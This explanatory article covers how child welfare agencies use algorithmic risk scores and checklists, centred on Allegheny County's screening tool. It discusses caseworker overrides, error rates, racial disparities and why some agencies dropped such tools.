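# Caseworker discretion and overrides of algorithmic screening in child welfare and social services

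## What happens when someone reports a child, and where does a risk score come in?

Algorithmic screening in child welfare and social services is the use of statistical scores to help officials decide which families to investigate, which jobseekers to train or which homeless people to house. Agencies usually leave the final decision to a caseworker or supervisor, who may override the score by departing from its recommendation. The best-studied tool in child protection is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania (the county around Pittsburgh) has used since August 2016. The AFST is a predictive risk model, which means it uses administrative records to estimate how likely a future event is, in this case that a court will remove a child from home within two years. Its developers wrote or co-wrote several of the main studies of its effects, and its critics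 wrote others.

### From the hotline call to the court

Suppose that a teacher in Pittsburgh calls the child abuse hotline about a seven-year-old who keeps arriving at school hungry and unwashed. The call becomes a referral, which is a report of suspected abuse or neglect of one or more children, and state staff sort it into one of two legal categories. Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals allege abuse as Pennsylvania's statute defines it. General Protective Services (GPS) referrals mostly allege neglect, in the sense that inadequate care may be putting a child at risk. The teacher has made a GPS referral, and a good deal turns on this, because state law obliges the county to investigate every CPS referral but leaves it to choose among the GPS ones. (Elsewhere in the United States "CPS" usually just means the child protection agency.)

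A screener, who may be a hotline worker, a supervisor or a team, decides whether the agency will investigate. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the steps in Allegheny. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the AFST. The hotline worker reads the allegation and looks up the child and the adults in the county's Data Warehouse, which holds earlier referrals, foster care placements, arrests and dealings with other county services. The worker then runs the AFST, which shows a risk score from 1 to 20 for most referrals. For the riskiest, it instead shows a notice that investigation is the default. The worker recommends screening the referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screening it out, which closes it without one. A supervisor reviews the recommendation and makes the final decision.

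If the supervisor agrees to screen in the teacher's referral, it goes to an investigator in a regional office, who does not see the score. The investigator visits the home, talks to relatives and teachers, may gather medical information, and must finish within 60 days of the report. During or after that time, the investigator and their own supervisor decide whether to open a case. If they do, a social worker monitors the family, which may accept services or be ordered by a court to use them. Removal, taking the child from home into foster care, requires a court order, which a judge may grant at any point if there are imminent and unresolved concerns for the child's safety.

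Rittenhouse and colleagues compiled 79,725 GPS referrals from 2010 to September 2019, excluding families with an open case. The most common allegations were inadequate physical care and a caregiver's substance abuse. Screeners screened in 44 percent of the referrals, and a child was removed within three months of about 5 percent of them.

The score therefore enters at a single point, early on, and people disagree about how much that point matters. In the Pulitzer Center's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), an Associated Press investigation, the county's human services director, Erin Dalton, played down the tool's role, arguing that any case that reaches court has attorneys on both sides, evidence and a judge. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, answered that the most consequential decision comes at the front end, since a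 child's chance of removal rises once an investigator is involved. Chor's argument seems stronger, because the later safeguards protect only against a wrongful removal. They don't help a family that should never have been investigated, or a child whose referral a screener closed by mistake.

Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a post on a blog critical of efforts to scale back child protection, draws on the federal government's annual report. Agencies nationwide received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. Some of the states with larger declines attributed the drop to centralized intake or new screening forms, so the share screened in reflects policy at least as much as the condition of children. The federal data exclude Pennsylvania's GPS referrals, and therefore the decisions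 that the AFST informs, although the state received 176,496 GPS referrals in 2024, compared with 41,070 CPS reports.

### Why agencies wanted a score and kept the screener

Hotline workers are a clear example of what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats. These are frontline officials, such as teachers, police officers and caseworkers, whose individual decisions add up to the policy the public experiences. They are important because they have discretion, meaning they can choose between lawful courses of action in a particular case. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the common ambivalence about discretion. It lets officials fit a decision to circumstances the rules don't cover, but it also means that the outcome for the hungry seven-year-old may depend on who picked up the phone.

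Allegheny had reasons to worry about the second possibility. Rittenhouse and colleagues recount that before August 2016, screeners relied on professional judgment alone. They could consult the Data Warehouse, but the county gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and could not tell whether they had looked. Screeners also didn't learn what happened to the families afterward, so they had little chance to improve. Dalton told the Associated Press that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information." A long record takes a person time to read, while a model can process all of it in the same way for every family.

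Other pressures were less specific to Pittsburgh. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) surveyed research on American child welfare in *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms*. They argue that such tools spread because overburdened, underfunded agencies had to show that their decisions were systematic and unbiased. Of the 50 publications they reviewed, 28 concerned the risk of future maltreatment. They also found that the literature mostly neglected caseworkers' perspectives.

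Haim and Vaithianathan mention legal, reputational and political reasons for not letting the model decide, and their study provides a more substantive one. The model they examined, in a large county in the western United States, did not use the facts in the current allegation. It estimated risk from the family's history, whereas the legal test is whether the reported conduct meets a statutory definition of harm or imminent danger. The model could therefore give a high score to a trivial call or a low score to a grave one.

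Los Angeles County has encountered the second problem. Since July 2025, three of its offices have used low scores to identify investigations that managers might close before anyone visits the family. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026), written by the model's developers, reports that the model and a set of further criteria together flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations in five months. Staff in all three offices said that the flagged cases sometimes included neglect referrals whose written narrative clearly called for an investigation. These families typically had little history with the agency, and so received low scores.

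Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the AFST as a tool to "support, not replace, professional judgment." Under that description, staff are responsible for the decision, but it is unclear how much weight their judgment carries once they have seen the score.

### Two kinds of error, and two ways of misusing advice

A screener makes a false positive error by sending a referral for investigation when the child was in no serious danger, and a false negative error by closing a referral when the child was in serious danger. In an invented example, 10 of 100 referrals involve a child who will come to serious harm unless someone steps in. If the screener sends 45 referrals for investigation, including 8 of those 10, there are 2 false negatives and 37 false positives. The false negative rate is 2 out of the 10, or 20 percent, and the false positive rate is 37 out of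 the other 90, or 41 percent.

If the screener becomes more cautious and screens in 60 reports instead of 45, catching 9, one more child is safe, but 14 more families undergo a needless investigation. More caution reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The case for a risk score is that it might reduce both by helping the screener make a better choice of which 45 reports to screen in.

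Haim and Vaithianathan expect agencies to over-investigate because a false negative puts more pressure on them than a false positive does. A false negative can end in a child's death, followed by publicity and political pressure on the agency, while a false positive burdens and stigmatizes a family.

The errors are also harder to count in real data than in the example, because no one observes the danger itself. Researchers commonly use removal as a stand-in. The Allegheny figures imply that about 2 in every 100 screened-out GPS referrals were followed by a removal within three months. Some of those may be false negatives, and others may reflect a later event that no screener could have foreseen. Removal is also a decision by the same child protection system, so an error rate based on it partly measures how well screeners predict the decisions of their colleagues and the courts.

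A worker can also misuse a score in two ways. Automation bias is following a machine's advice despite evidence against it, as when a screener closes a low-scoring referral even though the caller described an injury. Algorithm aversion is disregarding a machine's advice even when it is useful. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found something close to aversion. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When a score contradicted them, they said the algorithm relied too much on old history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. They did not object to the tool on principle. Whether this counts as aversion depends on whether the scores would have improved the decisions, and the Los Angeles offices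 made the same complaint about missing context.

A racial disparity is a difference between racial groups in the rate of a decision, and it may or may not reflect a difference in need or danger. Black residents make up 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's population, yet more than half of its referrals involve a Black child, so a disparity exists before any screener acts. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that before the AFST, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving a White child. The gap was 6 points among referrals that the model would have scored the same, and between 8.8 and 10.5 points among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment. Differences in risk appear to account for nearly half of the gap by the first measure but little of it by the second, so how much of the disparity looks unwarranted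 depends on how danger is measured.

### Which agencies use scores, and which gave them up

Allegheny still uses the AFST. Safe and Stable Futures, an advocacy group that favors such models, lists several other users in a 2026 handout: Northampton County in Pennsylvania, three counties in Colorado (Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer), Los Angeles County, and Idaho, which runs a model statewide. Agencies use the tools at different points in the process. Los Angeles scores referrals only after its hotline has screened them in. In 2025, the hotline screened in about 30,000 of 50,000 calls. The county more closely supervises investigations that score in the top tenth and involve a child aged ten or younger. It started with three offices in 2021 and added the last of its regional offices in June 2026.

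The number of agencies using these tools depends on how the tools are defined. The Pulitzer Center article cites an American Civil Liberties Union count of at least 11 jurisdictions that had deployed some algorithmic tool in child welfare by April 2022. StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reported in December 2025 that only a handful of agencies had adopted predictive models. Dalton explained in that article that other agencies fear their data are too poor.

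In one cautionary case, Illinois's child welfare department used a program called Rapid Safety Feedback to rank children's risk of death or serious injury after an allegation. According to Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software*, which summarized Chicago Tribune reporting, the program gave 4,100 children a 90 percent probability of death or serious injury and 369 children a 100 percent probability. It did not flag two children under two who died after multiple abuse allegations. The department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 program in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much," she told the Associated Press (2017). Eckerd Connects, the non-profit that supplied the program, stood by its model and blamed errors in the state's data. Even if Eckerd was right, that is a weak defense, because such a tool has to work with the records an agency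 actually has.

Oregon dropped its tool for different reasons. The state had used a hotline algorithm inspired by Allegheny's since 2018. Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk Algorithm* (2022) describes a staff email of May 19, 2022, in which a deputy director announced that its use would stop by the end of June. Officials told Ho and Burke, in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (2022), that the replacement would lead to better and more racially equitable decisions. The announcement came weeks after the Associated Press had reported that Allegheny's tool flagged Black children disproportionately. Tech Newsday's *Oregon Scraps AI Tool Used In Child Welfare System* (2022) reports a state spokesman's explanation that the algorithm did not fit the screening process the state was adopting. StateScoop still named Oregon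 as a user in late 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the withdrawal unless it was referring to a different model. California spent $195,273 exploring a statewide model by Putnam-Hornstein's team, but gave up the idea before adopting it, after looking into the effects on racial equity.

By contrast, the federal government is now encouraging the use of predictive models. In August 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) chose eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation for three-year pilots, at roughly $600,000 each, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Some will use models to sort hotline calls, and others to guide foster placements or cut paperwork. Yet in 2023 the Justice Department was reportedly scrutinizing Allegheny's tool, according to Nextgov's *HHS wants states to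 use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026).

Most American agencies still assess risk with forms that workers fill in by hand. ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief that argues for predictive models, calls these forms slow, prone to human error and barely predictive. Kentucky's hotline staff use one called a structured decision-making tool, according to the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*. The worker answers set questions, and the form's rules yield a recommended response. Critics of the state's intake process complain, among other things, that it fails to link repeated reports and to distinguish neglect from poverty.

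## How did caseworkers override the checklists that came before predictive models?

Child welfare agencies began using risk assessment forms in the 1980s, about three decades before the AFST. Many of the later forms came with written rules for overriding them. The most common system today is structured decision-making (SDM), a family of forms that includes Kentucky's hotline tool. Haim and Vaithianathan list uses for it at almost every stage of a case, from the first screening decision to closure.

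Agencies that use SDM assess immediate danger and the risk of future harm on separate forms. In Minnesota, a safety assessment covers the child's immediate danger during the investigation, and a risk assessment covers the likelihood of future maltreatment, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *The Use of Safety and Risk Assessment in Child Protection Cases* (2021). Most of what researchers know about overrides concerns the risk assessment, which workers complete toward the end of an investigation.

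### Expert opinion or past cases

Designers have chosen the questions on these forms in two ways. For a consensus instrument, experts agree on which family characteristics matter, and the worker assesses each one and then judges the overall risk. Ontario required its agencies to use a 23-item consensus instrument, which Shlonsky, Black and Barber (2007) set out to test in *The Reliability and Predictive Validity of a Consensus-Based, Child Welfare Risk Assessment*. For an actuarial instrument, such as the SDM risk forms, researchers follow past cases, find the characteristics most strongly associated with later maltreatment, and give them points that add up to a risk level. An actuarial instrument needs a separate override procedure because it produces this result without the worker's judgment, which is already part of a consensus instrument.

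Baird and Wagner (2000), in *Relative Validity of Actuarial--and Consensus-Based Risk Assessment Systems*, compared two consensus models with one actuarial model. They mainly tested whether each model sorted families into groups with clearly different rates of later maltreatment, and they concluded that the actuarial approach was more accurate. Both men worked for the National Council on Crime and Delinquency (NCCD), the non-profit that developed SDM, but other researchers have reached the same conclusion. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health*, a 2025 meta-analysis, cites D'Andrade and colleagues' review of seven tools, which also favored actuarial instruments.

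California's SDM risk form outperformed the consensus forms but was still not very accurate. It scored 0.63 on the area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy. Roughly, if you picked one family that went on to maltreat a child and one that did not, the form would rank the first as riskier 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. *Detection of unsafety in families with parental and/or child developmental problems* describes this as a poor result. The Dutch researchers adapted the form anyway because they knew of no suitable instrument that did better in everyday practice.

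### Adding up the points

Minnesota borrowed Michigan's risk assessment form, began using it in 1999, and later checked it against the records of Minnesota families. Haim and Vaithianathan note that many places skip this check and use the same scoring weights as everyone else. NCCD's *SDM Family Risk Assessment Supplemental Item Study* (2017) reprints the 2010 version of Minnesota's form, which has 12 questions about neglect and 13 about abuse.

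Suppose that the hungry seven-year-old lives in Minnesota with a four-year-old sister and their mother, who is 27. The agency has investigated one earlier referral about the family, found nothing and closed it. The worker would score the neglect questions like this:

| Neglect item | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Current report is for neglect | Yes | 1 |
| Current report is for educational neglect | No | 0 |
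| Earlier screened-in reports | One | 1 |
| Earlier neglect finding or opened case | No | 0 |
| Children in the home | Two | 1 |
| Youngest child is 2 or younger | No | 0 |
| Child has a developmental disability or emotional impairment | No | 0 |
| Adults in the home | One | 1 |
| Primary caregiver is 29 or younger | Yes | 1 |
| Caregiver has a history of domestic violence | No | 0 |
| Caregiver had an alcohol or drug problem in the past year | No | 0 |
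| Primary caregiver has or had a mental health problem | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | **5** |

A total of 0 to 2 is low risk, 3 to 5 is moderate, and 6 or more is high. If the family scores 0 on the abuse questions, it is at low risk of abuse and moderate risk of neglect. Its overall risk level is the higher of the two, moderate. State policy was to open a case for high-risk families and close the rest unless there were extenuating circumstances, so the agency would normally close this one. With one more point on the neglect questions, the family would be high risk and the agency would normally open a case.

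The worker then considers overrides. The rules require a policy override in listed circumstances, whatever the score. Minnesota's form lists four, each of which raises the family to high risk: sexual abuse by someone likely to have access to the child, a non-accidental injury to an infant, a serious non-accidental injury needing medical treatment, and the death of a sibling from abuse or neglect.

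The rules include these because the score can miss severe abuse. For example, a couple in their thirties with no history at the agency might have one child, a baby, with a fracture that the investigator finds one of them inflicted. The family could score just 1 point on each set of questions, which is low risk. According to the 2020 review by Saxena and colleagues, cases of severe abuse are outliers, and regression models fitted to more typical cases tend to predict them badly.

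A discretionary override rests on the worker's own judgment of the family. The worker writes down a reason, and the form has a line for the supervisor's approval. Under the 2010 rules, a discretionary override could only raise the risk level, and only by one step. The worker could move the seven-year-old's family from moderate to high, but could not lower the level of a family whose score overstated its risk. By 2017, Minnesota allowed workers to move the level one step in either direction with a supervisor's approval.

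NCCD endorsed that change, provided the worker documents the reason and the score has not already counted it. For example, a worker should not raise the seven-year-old's family to high risk because the mother is young and on her own, since the score already counts her age and the absence of a second adult.

### Did the overrides improve the predictions?

NCCD followed 8,307 Minnesota families for 18 months after a child welfare agency screened in a referral about them in 2013. Workers later found maltreatment in 1.8 percent of the families scored as low risk, 4.2 percent of those scored as moderate and 10.7 percent of those scored as high. The form therefore ranked the three groups in the right order, but it left perceptive workers plenty of room to improve on its scores, because about nine in ten high-risk families had no later finding, and the percentages imply that nearly half of the families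 with a finding had scored as low or moderate.

NCCD's study can't show whether workers' overrides improved on the form's ratings, because it used the risk levels from before any overrides. A proper test would compare families that scored as moderate and were raised to high by workers with moderate-scoring families that workers left alone. If the raised families had more maltreatment later, the workers had noticed something the form missed. But a family raised to high risk is more likely to get services, and if the services work, a correct override will look like a false alarm.

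The most direct evidence comes from California. *Effectiveness of California's Child Welfare Structured Decision-Making (SDM) Model* (Johnson, 2004) analyzed 7,685 families and found that maltreatment rose steadily with the score. *The validity and utility of the California Family Risk Assessment* (Johnson, 2011) also followed 7,685 reports, from five counties over two years, and compared how well the form and workers' own assessments predicted further maltreatment. Only 114 cases had both assessments. In those cases, according to a summary by Washington State's child welfare department (DCYF), the form did better than chance, while the workers' assessments were "invalid" as predictions.

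This is weak evidence against the idea that workers generally know better, because the 114 cases are 1.5 percent of the total and may well be unusual. The identical totals suggest that Johnson's two publications used the same data, in which case the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Research on overrides is thin in other fields too. *Betting Against the Odds*, a study of risk assessment in adult corrections, calls the override important but largely understudied.

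### Deciding first and filling in the form afterward

Counting overrides makes sense only if workers score the form honestly before deciding whether to depart from it. Fieldwork by Philip Gillingham and Cathy Humphreys in Queensland, Australia, and by Emily Bosk in the United States, describes workers who decided first and completed the form later, so the form recorded their decision without influencing it.

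Changing an answer can also hide a disagreement with the form. A worker who wants to open a case on the seven-year-old's family could use a discretionary override and give a reason. Or the worker could decide that the mother's low mood amounts to a mental health problem, which adds the sixth point and makes the family high risk with no override on file. The upward-only rule gave workers a further motive to change answers, since they had no other way to lower a family's risk level. A low override rate may therefore mean either that workers agree with the form or that they adjust their answers to get the risk level they want.

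Some workers may have avoided the form altogether. NCCD left 1,054 families out of its Minnesota study because their records included no risk assessment.

Agencies can look for such problems by checking forms against the rest of the file. In Florida, NCCD (2017) had reviewers ask whether the case narrative supported the items the worker had selected and whether any departure from the recommended action was explained. In a later round, NCCD's *SDM Risk Assessment Case Reading* (2019) found appropriately completed forms in 188 of 200 sampled investigations. However, a worker who decided before filling in the form could still complete it correctly and write a narrative to match.

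*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022), a paper by critics of these tools, makes a much larger comparison of forms with case notes. It examines the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a form that over 30 states adopted, which rates risk from 0 (none) to 5 (high). An overall rating of 2 or below led to a limited investigation in which nobody had to see the child. The researchers used data on 2,000 cases in which an earlier team had converted the workers' written notes into numerical codes, so they could compare each worker's ratings on the form with the same worker's notes.

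Workers' ratings on WARM often differed from what the notes described. Workers marked "no risk" on the corresponding item in 31.5 percent of cases whose notes described an unsafe home, 22.6 percent of those describing a family without basic resources, and 9.5 percent of those describing medical evidence of physical injury. Workers also rated risk higher than the notes suggested. In cases whose notes indicated no concern about the child's ability to protect itself, they rated that risk as moderate or higher 45 percent of the time.

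These figures aren't error rates for WARM, as Saxena and colleagues point out, because neither record is known to be correct. A worker might rate sexual abuse as high risk on the form because it happened, but write in the notes that there is no continuing risk because the mother has made the abuser leave. Workers may also have completed the two records at different times. Still, the mismatches show that an agency reading only the form would often get a different picture of the family from one reading the notes.

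The same study found that a parent's "cooperation with agency" was among the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. Each step up the scale for that item raised the odds of a risky classification by about half, with the other factors held constant. The item also correlated strongly with the worker's ratings of parenting skills and nurturance. Saxena and colleagues see this as a way for bias to enter, because the item measures how a parent responds to the caseworker rather than how safe the child is. The correlation alone can't rule out that a parent who refuses all help is more dangerous. But a parent may also be uncooperative because they are afraid of losing a child, and if the worker's irritation leads to several high ratings, one impression can look like several separate findings.

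### The case for the forms

Defenders of the forms reply that unaided judgment has the same weaknesses and is less consistent. American caseworkers average under two years in their jobs, and their impressions of risk vary widely. A form at least makes them all consider the same facts. *Risk Assessment in Child Protective Services* (Baird, Wagner and colleagues, 2001) compared consensus and actuarial models and found that different people rating the same case agreed more when they used the actuarial model. That advantage may shrink in daily practice, where the person filling in the form may have a decision to justify.

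The defenders also have some evidence that families did better. NCCD cites a 1995 evaluation in Michigan by Wagner, Hull and Luttrell, in which workers in pilot counties completed an actuarial risk form at the end of each investigation. The result helped determine whether to open a case and set how many times a month the worker had to see the family, with more visits for higher risk. Maltreatment fell significantly in the pilot counties relative to comparison counties, and a 1998 study of four Wisconsin counties had similar results. The Michigan study did not assign counties at random, and the pilot combined the form with the visiting schedule, so the improvement may have come mostly from directing more visits to high-risk families. That would still favor the form, since the agency needed some way to identify those families.

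Predictive risk models offered a way to keep workers from shaping the answers, because they draw on records the agency already holds. Their developers also argued that the models were more accurate than the checklists. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *California Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model Proof of Concept* describes work that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein began in 2016. In that work, a model built only from child protection records was better than California's SDM risk form at identifying children who would have chronic or intensive involvement with the system. The choice of outcome probably helped the model, since NCCD designed the SDM form to predict further maltreatment instead.

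## Who sees the score, and what does it take to override it?

An Allegheny screener cannot edit the AFST score the way a worker can adjust the answers on a risk assessment form. Screeners can still influence the score somewhat, though indirectly, because the tool uses the records of everyone they enter on the referral. A screener who still disagrees with the score has to override it, and how hard that is depends on what the screen shows and who must approve the decision.

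### What goes into the number

The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that Allegheny County's Data Warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people. The models in use since 2018 draw on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records. The county left race out, but officials acknowledge in the Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that other predictors, such as criminal justice history, correlate with it. Critics object that some predictors count poverty or disability against a family. The tool gives no score if the warehouse holds only details such as age and address for everyone on the referral, which was the case for about 10 percent of referrals in April 2017.

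The developers ranked past cases by each child's estimated probability of removal and divided the ranking into 20 equal groups, numbered by score. A score of 20 places a child in the riskiest 5 percent of past cases, and a score of 1 in the safest 5 percent. Because the score is a rank, a 20 doesn't mean twice the risk of a 10. Removal is far from certain even for a child who scores 20. In the developers' tests on old referrals, about half of the highest-scoring children whom the county had investigated entered foster care within two years, compared with 1 percent of the lowest-scoring.

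The screener sees only the highest score of any child on the referral. This keeps a child's high score from being masked by a sibling's low one, but it also makes high scores more common among referrals than among children, because each additional child is another chance for a high score. By design, scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of children. Yet 24 percent of referrals had a score that high and a child young enough for the county's high-risk rule, according to the developers' report on the second version, which Allegheny County published in April 2019.

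### The versions since 2016

The county hired two Stanford researchers to evaluate the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, date the main changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | Version 1 begins, with one model for removal and one for re-referral |
| November 2018 | Version 2 predicts removal only, and the high-risk and low-risk protocols begin |
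| July 2019 | Version 3 adds new data and recalculates the weights |
| October 2019 | The low-risk protocol expands to more families |

Version 1 used two logistic regression models, which add up weighted facts about a family and convert the total into a probability. One predicted removal if the county investigated, and the other predicted re-referral, meaning a new report about the child within two years, if it did not.

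The developers dropped the re-referral model for several reasons. A high score could come from a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling the hotline. Black children are most overrepresented at the point of referral, so a model that predicts referrals tends to overrepresent them too. Screeners also found many of the calls the model ranked highest didn't seem to need an investigation, and a comparison with hospital injury records suggested it added nothing to the removal model.

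Version 2 used LASSO, a method that penalizes large weights and so reduces many weights to zero. It kept 126 of 451 candidate variables. The developers also tried more complex methods, but they wanted a model the county could check and maintain. Version 2 had an area under the curve of 0.76. California's SDM form scored 0.63 on the same measure, but for a different outcome. The developers first reported 0.77 to 0.78 for Version 1, which was too high because some sibling groups were split between the data used to build the model and the data used to test it. The county later gave a figure of 0.70.

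Screeners also persuaded the county to change the model's inputs. Version 1 excluded the current allegation because the model was meant to estimate long-term risk, leaving screeners to assess the call itself. Version 2 included the allegation because this raised staff's confidence in the score. As a result, the roles of the model and the screener now overlap more. A screener who rates a family as higher risk than the score suggests because the caller described a filthy home may be counting a fact that is already part of the score, and the screen doesn't show what went into it.

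### When an 18 mattered more than a 19

Under Version 1, the tool labeled some referrals "mandatory screen-in." The label depended on the removal score alone, while the number on the screen could come from either model. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe the rule, which these invented scores for two households illustrate:

| Child | Removal score | Re-referral score |
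|---|---|---|
| First household, seven-year-old | **18** | 12 |
| First household, four-year-old | 14 | 10 |
| Second household, nine-year-old | 11 | **19** |
| Second household, six-year-old | 8 | 16 |

The first household's highest score, 18, comes from the removal model, so the tool applies the label and a supervisor must approve closing the referral. The second household's highest score is 19, but its highest removal score is 11. The screener therefore sees a 19 with no label, and the score places no special condition on closing the referral.

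The county set the threshold this way to catch as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of a fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse, and predicted re-referral is a poor guide to that risk. But the display was confusing. A screener who knew the rule could work out that a 19 without a label came from the re-referral model, but a 16 could have come from either model, so it could mean a serious risk of removal or only that someone was likely to report the family again.

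Supervisors could override the "mandatory" label if they documented their reasons, which the county then reviewed. They screened in 61 percent of labeled referrals between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). For unlabeled referrals, the share screened in was 47 percent in the high band (15 to 20), 42 percent in the medium band (10 to 14) and 31 percent in the low band (1 to 9).

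In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), university researchers working independently with county data, found that supervisors overrode the label and screened out 21 percent of the children who had it, compared with the county's figure of 39 percent. They counted children, whereas the county counted referrals, and they excluded families who already had an open case. Excluding those families may explain much of the gap. Until September 2017, screeners typically closed new referrals about them because the agency was already involved. If the county's figure includes these referrals, some of the overrides it counts were unrelated to doubts about the score.

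### The high-risk and low-risk protocols

Since November 2018, a notice has replaced the numeric score for families at either end of the scale. The high-risk protocol applies when the highest score is above 17 and the referral includes a child below an age cutoff, though the county's documents differ on whether 16-year-olds are included. Under this protocol, the software selects a screen-in by default, and a supervisor must explicitly approve any decision to close the referral and justify it in writing.

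The low-risk protocol recommends screening out a referral. At first, it covered families whose highest score was below 11 and whose children were all 12 or older, which was 4 percent of referrals. Since October 2019, it has covered families with scores up to 12 and no children under seven. For a seven-year-old only child with a score of 12, the screener would have seen the score before the change and a low-risk notice after it. If the referral also included a four-year-old sister, the protocol would not apply under either rule.

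A research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) gives the same cutoffs for April 2024, with the high-risk rule covering children under 16. The county's current web page doesn't list the cutoffs. In 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues still treated Version 3 as the latest model.

Accounts differ on whether a screener needs a supervisor to reject the low-risk recommendation. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screening in such a referral requires no supervisor approval. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe the screen-out as a default that stands unless an intake supervisor overrides it. Both accounts may be true in practice, since a supervisor makes the final decision on every referral. The paperwork differs more clearly between high-risk and low-risk overrides, because the county's documents mention a written justification only for closing a high-risk referral.

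Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared screening before the AFST with screening from October 2019 to March 2021. The share of high-risk children whom screeners sent for investigation rose from 51 to 82 percent, and the share of low-risk children fell from 31 to 19 percent. The protocols don't account for all of this change. In July 2019, the county began fully investigating most new referrals about families with open cases, which would raise the screen-in rate regardless of what the tool displayed. The pandemic also began partway through the later period. After the researchers adjusted for open cases and other differences, the high-risk share still rose by 21 percentage points, and the low-risk share fell by 7.

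The developers tested whether the high-risk line marks real danger by checking it against records from the children's hospital that most local families use. High-risk children had 1.46 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an abusive injury. As a placebo test, the developers also looked at cancer, which a measure of maltreatment shouldn't predict. They saw no strong correlation and concluded that the tool identified only the risk of abuse-related injuries. But among non-Black children, those rated high-risk had 1.68 times the odds of a cancer visit and 1.60 times the odds of a visit for an abusive injury, and both results were statistically significant. The cancer result may be chance. It may also mean that high-scoring children appear more often in hospital records for any reason, in which case the injury figures overstate how well the score detects abuse.

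### Who may look, and when

Field screeners, who gather missing information before a decision, gained access to the score in 2018. In 2019, investigators and the courts still had no access. The county had restricted access out of caution, but in the *Frequently-Asked Questions*, officials complained that too many high-risk cases still went without services after an investigation. They were considering whether to show the score to investigation supervisors and whether it could replace the state's risk assessment form. They worried that wider use would give one method too much weight or reinforce the agency's past behavior.

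The second worry is serious because the model is trained on removals. If a high score made investigators more likely to seek a removal, the score would help cause the removal it predicts, and the model would look more accurate as a result. Withholding the score from investigators guards against this, and their separate offices make it harder for them to learn it by word of mouth.

When the screener sees the score also matters. Cheng and colleagues describe screeners making their own recommendation before running the tool, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues say the tool comes first. Recommending first gives the supervisor an opinion that the score hasn't influenced, but it can also delay the score. In late 2017, short-staffed and facing more calls, screeners began sorting referrals into piles by how serious they sounded. Some in the least serious pile turned out to be high-risk when someone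 ran the tool, sometimes a week or two later. The county discovered the practice largely by luck and now monitors how long each step takes.

Other agencies use scores differently. In Colorado, teams screen referrals and may choose to consult a score. Rittenhouse and colleagues contrast the purely informational score that another research team tested there with Allegheny's default. Northampton County, also in Pennsylvania, gives supervisors a score during investigations, the stage at which Allegheny hides it. Los Angeles also uses its scores only after the hotline decision. In both counties, the people who see the score can compare it with what an investigator has found in the home, which an Allegheny screener can't do. But showing the score closer to the decision about removal also risks the feedback that Allegheny tried to avoid.

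### Arguments over the rules

A visible number lets a screener tell a 4 from a 14 and weigh it against the call. But it comes without reasons, and the bands exaggerate small differences, since a 14 counts as medium and a 15 as high. Veale (2019), in *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, a draft review of a different county program, warns of automation bias wherever staff handle cases with the score in view. Showing only a high-risk notice does little to reduce that bias, because the notice is itself a strong hint. It does prevent people from dismissing an 18 as borderline, but it also hides the difference between an 18 and a 20 from someone deciding whether to override, and that loss seems to outweigh the benefit.

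The case for a default is based on what screeners did without one. Before the AFST, they closed the referrals of a quarter of the children the model would have rated highest-risk and sent 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases for investigation. A default makes someone look again at a family with a long history when the latest call sounds minor. Screeners can still use their judgment to override it, unlike a mandatory threshold, which researchers have only simulated.

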